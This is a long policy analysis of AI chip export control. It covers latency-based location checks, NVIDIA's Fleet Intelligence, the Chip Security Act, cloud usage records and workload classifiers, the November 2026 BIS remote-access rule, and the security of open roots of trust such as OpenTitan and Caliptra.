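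Two later cases are smaller or less well documented. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million of GPU servers to China with shipping documents for Malaysia and Singapore. That August, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of NVIDIA's B300, a chip from its recent Blackwell line.

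NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any chip diversion. The company now says the diversion in recent court cases comes to "less than one half of one percent", presumably of its sales. Court cases include only the shipments that investigators found, so total diversion could be higher.

Some smugglers deliver the chips to the approved country first. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes a reported case involving 2,400 AI chips. The smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, installed the chips in a local data center to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Weekly checks would be more likely to catch this than a single visit.

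### How a delay becomes a distance

Delay-based location checks time an attestation, the signed reply by which a chip proves its identity. They rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and starts a clock.
2. The chip sends back its signed reply.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature to establish which chip replied.
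4. The verifier converts the delay into a maximum distance.

The conversion is simple:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

In optical fiber, light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the reply takes 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most ½ × 8 × 200 = 800 kilometers away, with the ½ included because the signal travels both ways.

A chip that replies slowly may still be nearby, because cables take detours, routers are busy and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Each millisecond of such delay adds 100 kilometers to the maximum distance the test can infer. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but no reply time can prove that it is far away.

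For export control, a rough bound on a chip's location is often enough. Mainland China is about 2,000 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 20 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China, though the reply time doesn't show whether it is in Malaysia or Singapore. Ruling out China is harder from Hanoi, which is only about 140 kilometers from the Chinese border, because a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds.

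With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this approach for internet and satellite links and presents network measurements as a complement to other checks. Satellite navigation is a poor substitute because GPS signals are too weak to reach chips inside a data center and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

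### Tests so far

Engineers have demonstrated the signed version on NVIDIA H100s. Transformer reports that they used ordinary rented servers from Google Cloud Run as landmarks, which suggests that a verifier could start without building its own network. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary", and neither account gives its accuracy.

For the preprint *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) rented GPUs from cloud providers and tested whether a customer with no special access could check the advertised location. From one machine, supposedly in Sofia, they tried to measure the delay to 48 public stations with known positions, and 30 answered. For two other machines, they measured in the opposite direction, using probes from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide public measurement network, to time the route to each machine.

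| Machine | Stations or probes used | Tightest single bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machine, Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Ruled out nine of ten false locations, all but Reykjavik |
| NVIDIA V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the advertised site; ruled out all 11 false locations |
| NVIDIA B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the advertised site; ruled out all 11 false locations |

The B200 result depended on a probe that happened to be close by and measured a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds. The researchers discarded a 169th probe because its delay was physically impossible for its registered position, so the probes need checking too. In Sofia, most of the false locations were on other continents, including Sydney and Tokyo, and ruling those out is easier than distinguishing neighboring countries.

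These tests measured the distance to the server, not to a chip that signed a reply. To identify the GPU, Alpay and Alpay used a separate "fingerprint", a map of how long each part of the chip takes to reach different parts of its memory. The map stayed almost unchanged during six hours at full load, and they used it to tell two Blackwell chips apart without error. But the two chips were different products, and the researchers rely on earlier work by others for telling apart chips of the same model.

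The H100 demonstration tested the signature, and the 2026 measurements tested the distance. No published trial appears to have combined the two on a large number of chips, let alone chips whose owners had a reason to cheat.

### Costs and blind spots

The cost estimates come mainly from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank where Grunewald works, which favors stronger enforcement. It puts the firmware work at under $1 million. A network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or about $25,000 per server. CSET similarly found in September 2026 that delay checks were the cheapest of the main options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be small next to the $300 million of servers in the October case.

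These figures leave out the people who follow up when chips don't reply. A chip can reply only after someone installs it and connects it to a network. If smugglers divert a shipment on the way, as the October suspect allegedly did, the only sign is that the chips never reply. The replicas in the Super Micro case could not have signed a reply either, and the 2,400 chips in Malaysia would have stopped replying when they left. But chips also stop replying when they fail, or when their owner switches them off or restricts their network access. To find out why a chip isn't replying, an overseer needs a register of where each chip should be and staff to investigate.

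Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend combining several methods, with delay checks running continuously and inspectors visiting when something looks wrong. They also propose a check that does not require a working chip, in which BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Technicians routinely remove GPUs from servers; in one study of 1,056 GPUs at a supercomputing center, they replaced about 0.45% each year. An embassy would need secure storage and people who can recognize a counterfeit.

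Owners who control both the hardware and its network connection can interfere with remote checks to some extent. CNAS points out that commercial chip security is not usually built to withstand a well-resourced owner with physical access. A check that makes smuggling slower and more expensive is still useful against small resellers and shell companies.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software can report where the company's GPUs are. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 as an opt-in service that data center operators install to track power use, heat and faults, and it became generally available in May 2026. A small program on each server, called an agent, reads data from the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The software cannot disable a GPU or change how one works, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs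 are running worldwide*.

NVIDIA has said more about locating chips in private than in public. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that an NVIDIA official said in December 2025 that communication delays between a chip and NVIDIA's servers could give the chip's approximate location. NVIDIA also confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether that could prevent smuggling. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in technical talks with him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,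 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster cosponsors the tracking bill, so his account is not neutral, but NVIDIA's own software makes it believable.

NVIDIA then made the software compulsory for some customers. In November 2026 it began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enroll if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30 it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the stated purpose, to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits".

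There are several reasons for caution about what this will achieve:

- Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small number next to the millions that companies have asked to ship to China alone.
- NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide says that the agent supports attestation only on Blackwell and newer GPUs. It also runs on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without a signed identity, so an auditor has to trust the server that sends the report.
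- NVIDIA has given no timetable and has not explained exactly how it will verify location in an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It has not disclosed any penalties either, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes.
- The requirement reaches companies that want a continuing relationship with NVIDIA. A shell company that plans to disappear after one order has little to lose by ignoring it.

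### Clues that need no cooperation

Outsiders have found some traces of diverted chips without the owners' help. In October 2026 the security firm Lava reported that careless operators had left GPU monitoring pages open to the internet. It counted 4,724 NVIDIA GPUs, including 32 B300s, on pages with Chinese network addresses. Lava warned that its finding did not establish any violation and that a network address does not prove location, because traffic can pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere. A delay measurement could help locate the hardware if someone had a landmark near the suspected site.

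Published AI models can also contain evidence of which chips were used to train them. When developers begin training, they fill the model with pseudo-random numbers, and NVIDIA's software divides that job according to the number of compute units on the chip. A Hopper chip has 132 units and the main Blackwell versions have 148 or 152, so each leaves a different statistical pattern. UnemploymentLabs, an independent research group, says it found Blackwell patterns in DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3.1 and two other Chinese models. The method needs the model's published weights. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* explains that it does not reveal where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. A Chinese company could have rented the same chips in another country.

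### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Congress is close to making some form of tracking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026. The Senate then put the measure in its draft of the annual defense bill. The Trump administration had not endorsed it by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include the measure in the defense bill, along with the Match Act on chipmaking equipment. As of December 4, Congress had neither released the final text nor voted on it. Eastland reports that the bills had changed only minimally.

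Press accounts differ on what the act would require. Asianet Newsable says it mandates location verification. Eastland describes "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which is broader. Avellar and Grunewald quote wording, apparently from the bill as introduced, that requires "location verification" but does not specify a technique.

The committee's text from March supports the broader reading. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the relevant passages, though she says she has no legal training. A "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the definition expressly includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Delay checks are another option. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which would have to allow reliable verification, as far as practicable, of whether someone has illegally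 diverted the chip. Unless the final text differs, the department could therefore comply without requiring any delay checks.

The March version gives the department a year to require a mechanism for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Within the same year, it must write a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism shows signs of tampering or fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. A requirement for stronger mechanisms might not take effect until late 2030. The original bill set 180 days for the first two steps.

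Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, and the Super Micro indictment suggests why surprise matters. She also regrets that the bill allows but does not require the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Without such a record, it would be hard to tell a missing chip from one that was never expected to report its location.

### What openness changes

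NVIDIA publishes the source code of its Fleet Intelligence agent "for auditability", under a license that lets anyone modify it. A data center owner in Malaysia can read the code and confirm that the agent reports temperatures, serial numbers and network delays but no customer data. This should make tracking easier to accept for foreign buyers who fear a hidden back door, a concern that Chinese regulators have raised. But the installation guide lists a package marked "proprietary" among the components the agent needs, and the owner cannot see what NVIDIA infers from the data.

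Publishing the agent also lets an owner write a version that reports something false, which matters if the overseer relies on the agent's word. With attestation, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the agent only passes the reply on. An owner who edits the agent can block or delay the reply but cannot forge the signature without the key. Publication therefore weakens oversight only a little on Blackwell chips, but more on Hopper chips, where Fleet Intelligence has no attestation.

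Firmware that owners can replace is a harder case, because it runs on the chip itself and cannot prove that it is unaltered. The root of trust can still reveal a change if the firmware has no access to the root of trust's key. For a delay check, that key matters more than the firmware. As long as the key stays inside the chip, even altered firmware cannot make a signed reply from Shenzhen reach Kuala Lumpur faster than light allows.

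A small company that builds an accelerator from published cores would still have to install a key in every chip at the factory, keep the certificates and arrange for landmarks, as NVIDIA has done. The March text of the Chip Security Act applies to exported chips, so an open design would not obviously be exempt. On-site audits may suit such a company better, at least at first. The fingerprint that Alpay and Alpay measured needs no key from the maker and could in principle also help, but they wrote their probe in CUDA and tested it only on NVIDIA's GPUs.

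None of this applies to chipmakers that have no duty to take part. Huawei does not have to build a location function for American use into its Ascend chips, and BIS cannot require a Chinese foundry's domestic customers to answer a landmark server. Critics of the Chip Security Act argue that tracking could send buyers to Huawei, although Transformer noted in 2025 that Chinese chips were still far behind in quality and quantity. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same methods could later verify an international agreement on AI. That would require China to put keys in its own chips and let outsiders check the replies. Publishing the source code for the root of trust would probably make this easier to negotiate, since each side could inspect the circuit the other asked it to trust.

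## What cloud providers' records can show about who uses compute

A location check can confirm that an accelerator is still in Malaysia, but not which company is using it. Chinese companies that could not buy NVIDIA's best chips have rented them over the internet from data centers elsewhere in Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this demand to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips. Renting requires no smuggling, and the cloud company may be the only outsider that knows who the customer is.

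### What a provider already records

Cloud providers keep detailed records to bill their customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the type of accelerator, the chip-hours used (one chip-hour is one accelerator running for one hour), the layout of the network between chips, power draw and bandwidth. Providers also use these records to improve their services and detect fraud. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that providers also keep such records for governments and help verify what their customers do.

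Chip-hours are enough for an estimate of how much computation a customer did:

operations = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A customer who rents 1,000 of them for 30 days at 40% utilization performs about 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations. The provider may not know the utilization, but it cannot exceed 100%, so the customer performed at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations at 16 bits, or twice that at 8 bits. The provider can therefore rule out a very large training run without reading any code.

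The other records help show what the customer was doing. A company that trains one large model needs fast links between all its chips, whereas a company that uses a model to answer users' questions can spread the work over machines that barely communicate. Neither pattern is proof, however, and some customers, for example, rent a well-connected cluster for something other than training a large model.

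Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as deployable today, but notes that each provider knows only about its own machines. A customer who uses three providers appears in three sets of records that nobody combines, and a developer that uses only its own data center doesn't appear in any provider's records.

### Recognizing training from the outside

A classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, might recognize training automatically. Ansari, citing Heim and colleagues, reports that classifiers trained on data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The classifiers used the cluster's power consumption and network bandwidth, and the activity of the accelerator's cores and memory on each machine.

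*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes how researchers produced the data by running common neural networks for images, language and graphs on a university cluster called TX-Gaia and labeling the jobs by hand. They recorded processor and memory use, GPU temperature, file traffic and the scheduler's log. The labeled set has 3,430 jobs and more than 17,000 GPU recordings, or about five GPUs per job.

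A cloud company should not expect 95% accuracy when classifying its own customers' jobs. In the study, the researchers knew what every job was, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Leading AI models also train on tens of thousands of chips, compared with five in the study. The labeled jobs were all neural networks, so a classifier trained only on them could distinguish one kind of network from another but would have no examples of other work, such as weather simulations.

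Even if the classifier really were 95% accurate, most of the jobs it flagged would be false alarms when large training runs are rare. Suppose that a provider handles 10,000 jobs, 20 of which are large training runs, and that the classifier mislabels 5% of each kind. It flags 19 of the 20 runs, along with about 500 other jobs. The provider can avoid most of these false alarms by checking chip-hours first and using the classifier mainly on the largest customers, since few rent a thousand accelerators for a month.

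In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Researchers have since begun to do so. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses more than 100 hours of hardware signals from 152 workloads. Of the 93 training workloads, 59 were disguised as inference (running a finished model) or as something unrelated to AI. The classifier relies on signals that software can read without slowing the customer's job. WAVE, a system that uses more detailed signals, identified inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy, but its measurements made programs at least 13 times slower.

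A dishonest operator can still falsify the signals, because they pass through software on its own machines. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by using a coil outside the cable to measure the electric current that an NVIDIA H200 drew, taking ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. The 930 recordings covered 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. His classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Training was particularly recognizable by the optimizer update, a step that adjusts the model's parameters and does not occur in inference. Gargiulo made another 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways.

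His method needs no help from the operator's software, but someone has to place a sensor next to each GPU. An inspector outside the building has at best one electricity meter for thousands of them. Ansari notes that the amount of power reveals little, because a climate simulation can draw as much as a training run. The rhythm may reveal more, since training repeats the same cycle of steps. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the load behind a single meter as follows:

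total power = one dominant training run + smaller training runs + fine-tuning jobs

It compares this with the same data center after inference has replaced the dominant run. The inspector has to find one strong signal among several weak ones, which is hard because the smaller runs have rhythms in the same range as the large one. This is a simulation, and a real operator could also vary the rhythm on purpose.

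Provider records are good evidence when the provider is honest and the customer is not trying hard to hide. If the provider colludes with its customer, an overseer would need sensors inside the data center, and their accuracy with thousands of GPUs is still unknown.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The United States now uses its chip export rules to obtain information about cloud customers. Under section 744.24 of the export regulations, in force since November 19, 2026, a supplier needs a license for advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it wants to stop such companies from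 using American chips remotely to train advanced models.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the count includes only the computing power these companies can use, not the data center's total. A cloud company in Japan with 10,000 H100s would be below the limit if it rented 400 of them to one Chinese customer. If it rented 400 more to another Chinese customer, the total would be about 12.7 million TPP and its next chip shipment would need a license.

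Moving the second customer to another building on the same system would not solve the operator's problem, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough for sites to count as linked. The law firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves these customers from the rest.

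Suppliers have to check both the data center and its customers. They must obtain the data center's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who its customers are and whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data center cannot or will not supply this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This puts pressure on operators that BIS could not easily inspect, because an operator that withholds this information may be unable to buy chips.

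According to Holland & Knight, a license is also necessary if the supplier has reason to know that an intermediary, such as a customer from Singapore, is using the data center to train a model for a Chinese company. An operator that starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after the chips are delivered needs a license even if the chips stay in the same rack, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer.

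BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts computing power that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, if the supplier reports the arrangement. Data centers that were already above the limit when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition such a license would lift.

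A separate part of the rule now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The requirement applies regardless of who will use the chips, but companies with an American parent are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. According to the National Law Review, the reports must name the parties and their ultimate parents and give the number of chips and their total processing performance. They give BIS a partial register of chips in Southeast Asia going to the companies it trusts most, while license applications provide information about the other companies.

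The rule leaves at least one large gap, since it does not, by its terms, prevent a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data center, because those chips have not left the country. The US government can regulate American providers in other ways, but no general KYC duty is in force to replace the one in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Its legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside the export regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over cloud access. The House passed that bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already required a license if a Chinese company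 remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power, and it invites companies that broke this rule to report themselves. A court may ask why BIS wanted a new law if it already had the power.

Congress has considered another approach to overseas data centers in the AI Overwatch Act, a bill by Brian Mast. Its main purpose is to let Congress review chip sales to China, but it would also let American companies that meet security standards send chips to data centers in friendly countries without a separate license each time. Like the BIS rule, it depends on American control over the chips.

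### How much training 12 million TPP allows

The BIS limit is a speed, whereas the European Union's AI Act uses a total. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The two limits can be compared by calculating how long a customer just at the American limit would take to reach the European one:

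12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 TPP per H100 ≈ 758 H100s

758 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁵ ÷ (3.0 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 33 million seconds ≈ 386 days

The 40% utilization is close to what Meta reported for Llama 3. At the 30% that Huawei reached with Pangu Ultra MoE, the run would take about 514 days. If the developer used 8-bit arithmetic throughout and kept utilization at 40%, it would take about 193 days.

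A Chinese company could therefore stay just under the limit at one foreign data center and still reach the EU threshold in a little over a year. Few developers would want to wait that long for one model, so the rule probably makes it impractical to train a leading model at a single site. It does less to prevent fine-tuning, inference or the training of small models, all of which are possible with 758 H100s.

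It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit, 334 of NVIDIA's B200s or 223 of its B300s according to the National Law Review. The limit is also lower than those in earlier US rules. The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. Executive Order 14110 asked for reports only on clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits.

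### Rules that depend on whose chip it is

BIS can require customer checks only because the data center's operator wants chips that are subject to US export rules. The EU counts operations regardless of which chip performed them. A KYC law would apply to the cloud company whatever chips it uses.

The best-known KYC proposal, Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), recommends that the US government work with industry to introduce such a scheme. Microsoft had suggested something similar. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would find out who their large customers are, who owns them and what they want the compute for. They would also add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of a legal threshold.

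| Rule | What triggers it | Data center with only US-controlled chips | Only chips outside US control | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS remote-access rule | Computing power available to companies from listed countries | Applies | Does not apply | Applies to the US-controlled chips; unclear whether the others count toward the limit |
| BIS license for five countries | Destination of the chip | Applies | Does not apply | Applies to the US-controlled chips |
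| EU AI Act threshold | Total operations used to train a model offered in the EU | Applies | Applies | Applies to the sum |
| Proposed KYC scheme | Customer's identity and amount of compute | Applies | Applies, if the law covers the provider | Applies, but the provider must convert chip-hours to a common unit |

Some non-American chips are still under US control. BIS has kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule, which also covers advanced chips that foreign foundries make with American equipment, and it presumes that Huawei's Ascend chips are among them.

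A data center that mixes US-controlled chips with others is the most awkward case. Suppose an operator in Thailand rents a Chinese company 500 H100s and 500 equally fast chips that are outside US control. The H100s have 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit, but all 1,000 chips together have 15.8 million. WilmerHale's summary of the rule refers to the sum of all advanced chips in a group, which could include the other 500. BIS would have to decide whether it does. On a related question, BIS has decided that an operator cannot avoid US controls by building American chips into a foreign-made server, however small their share of the server's value.

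The EU threshold avoids this difficulty because it counts an operation on an Ascend the same as one on an H100. But the EU has to rely on the developer's figure. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to verify how much compute a developer used. Provider records could supply one, even when a developer uses several kinds of chip, because the provider can multiply the chip-hours on each kind by its speed and add the results.

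Openness affects these rules indirectly. If open software makes it easier to move from NVIDIA's chips to Huawei's, as DeepSeek is trying to do, a cloud company can more easily do without American hardware. It would then have no American supplier asking for its customer list, though the government of the country where it operates could still ask. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Such a requirement can cover both Chinese and American chips, but it depends on Malaysia being willing to enforce it, perhaps against some of its largest investors.

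### Training across many sites and providers

All these thresholds are easier to apply if a training run takes place in one building, but large runs no longer do. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reports that a single site often cannot supply enough electricity and cooling, so Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks that join several sites. Smaller companies can already buy this as a service. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes two data centers 83 kilometers apart, connected by 12 strands of optical fiber, that customers can use as one cluster.

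This kind of expansion causes little trouble for record keeping because one company runs both sites and bills the customer for the total. The sites would also almost certainly count as linked under the BIS rule.

Training over the ordinary internet on machines with different owners is harder to track. In standard training, the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast links. With Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps several hundred steps. The sites then exchange only the changes to their copies, combine them and all continue from the resulting model. They communicate hundreds of times less often, so an ordinary internet connection can be enough.

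Training runs using such methods are still small. In 2025 the American startup Nous Research began training a 40-billion-parameter model, Consilience, over the internet. Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, is among the largest completed examples. Independent participants trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly a thousand times as many. The 758 H100s that the BIS rule allows at one data center could have trained Covenant-72B in about 18 days.

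So nobody has yet made significant use of decentralized training to avoid a compute threshold, and a developer who wanted a model of that size had easier options. The gap could shrink, since participants could add more machines and the methods are improving. Low thresholds would become avoidable first. A company could split a run of 10²⁵ operations among ten providers, each supplying 76 H100s for a little over a year. Each provider would see a modest customer at a tenth of the BIS limit, and some might not know about the others. To hide a run as large as Grok 4's in the same way, with no provider seeing more than 10²⁵ operations, the company would need 50 providers and nearly 38,000 H100s for 386 days, even if splitting the run did not reduce efficiency.

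It is doubtful whether the BIS rule would catch the ten-provider version. The sites might count as linked because they work on one model through digital connections, but a chip supplier needs a license only if it knows this or is aware that it is highly probable. The EU rule would apply in full because it concerns the model, but the EU would have no single set of records to check. Governments could address this by having providers report large customers to one authority, which would add up the usage of all accounts with the same owner. Ownership checks are more useful here than classifiers, because each of the ten pieces looks like ordinary small-scale training.

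Any scheme that relies on cloud companies would miss people who contribute their own machines, as in some internet projects. These participants can currently handle models with tens of billions of parameters. A threshold low enough to include them would also cover many university groups and small firms.

### What customers would have to reveal

Cloud customers store trade secrets, medical data and private messages on rented machines, and providers promise to keep them confidential. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, raises the concern that governments could go beyond usage and billing information and make providers open and disclose customers' data to find out what the compute is used for. A provider that can read a customer's model can also copy it, and the largest cloud companies develop AI models of their own.

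Egan and Heim's scheme avoids the worst of this by using only chip-hours and identity, and only for large customers. The provider already has the chip-hours and at least a billing name, so the main new requirement is to check who owns the customer. A small company that rents eight GPUs would notice no change. But the totals are still sensitive, because a competitor who learned that a developer had just rented 20,000 accelerators for three months could guess when the developer's next model would appear. The authority that collects the reports would therefore have to protect them well.

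When totals are not enough, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests letting customers prove specific facts about their work without revealing their code or data. The customer would run the job in the chip's confidential computing mode, and the hardware would sign a statement such as "this was inference" or "this run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations". Current attestation covers the firmware, so someone would first have to build the measuring function and extend the signature to it. The customer would have to trust the chip maker instead of the cloud company.

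The BIS rule has fewer safeguards. A data center must give its chip supplier enough information from its customer checks to satisfy BIS, so NVIDIA may learn who rents from the companies that buy its chips, including customers with no connection to China. European and Asian operators may dislike giving this information to an American company that can pass it to the US government. They can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and could ask for an independent auditor to examine the customer list and tell the supplier only whether the data center is above the limit.

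## What laboratory tests show about the security of open and closed chips

A signed location reply or usage report is worth little if the owner can extract the chip's secret key or run forbidden firmware. Publishing a chip's design can both help defenders find and repair such flaws, as supporters of open hardware say, and help attackers find them, as critics say.

Cryptographers have mostly favored open designs since 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out his rules for military ciphers. Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers who follow it should lose little by publishing, because they never relied on keeping the design secret. But the principle is a design assumption, and gives no reason to expect that anyone will read a published design or report its flaws. It also fits chips less well than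 ciphers. Kerckhoffs wanted users to be able to change the key easily, whereas a chip's factory secret usually stays the same for life, and an attacker may be able to examine the chip in a laboratory.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

The two best-known open roots of trust are OpenTitan and Caliptra. OpenTitan's first product is a separate security chip with a RISC-V core. Google and its partners developed it over seven years, the nonprofit lowRISC maintains the project, and Nuvoton makes the chip. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale and that Google expected to use it in its data centers later that year.

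Caliptra is a block that designers build into larger data center chips, such as processors, GPUs and storage drive controllers. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project, and their committee decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) counts Caliptra among the open roots of trust already in production, but neither source names a product that contains it.

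| | OpenTitan | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Chip source code, firmware, documentation, catalog of physical tests | Specification, chip source code, firmware |
| Secret | Each chip's keys; the maker's signing key; the foundry's process data | The same, and usually the design of the chip around it |
| Use | Chromebooks; planned for Google's data centers | Data center chips |

Although OpenTitan's design is public, a chip's owner can replace only their own part of the firmware, not the part that checks it. The boot code, which is fixed in the chip at the factory, accepts the next stage of firmware only if the chip's maker has signed it. That stage then checks the owner's firmware against the owner's key.

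### What reviewers found in the code

In 2023 Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to examine an early version of Caliptra's firmware. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports 26 findings from 30 person-days of work. The reviewers rated two as high risk, none as critical and half as informational only. One of the high-risk flaws was in the boot code. Caliptra shared a circuit for computing data fingerprints (hashes) with the rest of the chip and did not lock it properly. A malicious component elsewhere in the chip could interfere at the right moment and make Caliptra load a malicious firmware image after checking a clean one. The developers fixed 25 of the findings, including this one, and accepted the last as a minor risk.

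The audit is good evidence that expert review improves a root of trust, but weaker evidence that publishing the code does, because Microsoft could have shown the auditors private code under a confidentiality agreement. Publication did let outsiders read the findings and check the repairs. The one obstacle the auditors reported was that they had to work from an older draft of a specification that Caliptra follows, because the newest draft was available only to members of a standards group.

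AI has since made this kind of review much cheaper. MacDonald and colleagues built Mjolnir, a group of AI agents that looks for flaws in roots of trust:

1. One agent reads the project's documents and summarizes what the chip must protect and whom it trusts.
2. Other agents each examine one source file and report suspected flaws.
3. A skeptical agent rejects reports that the code does not support.
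4. Another agent tries to demonstrate each remaining flaw in the project's own simulator or test software, without changing the code under test.

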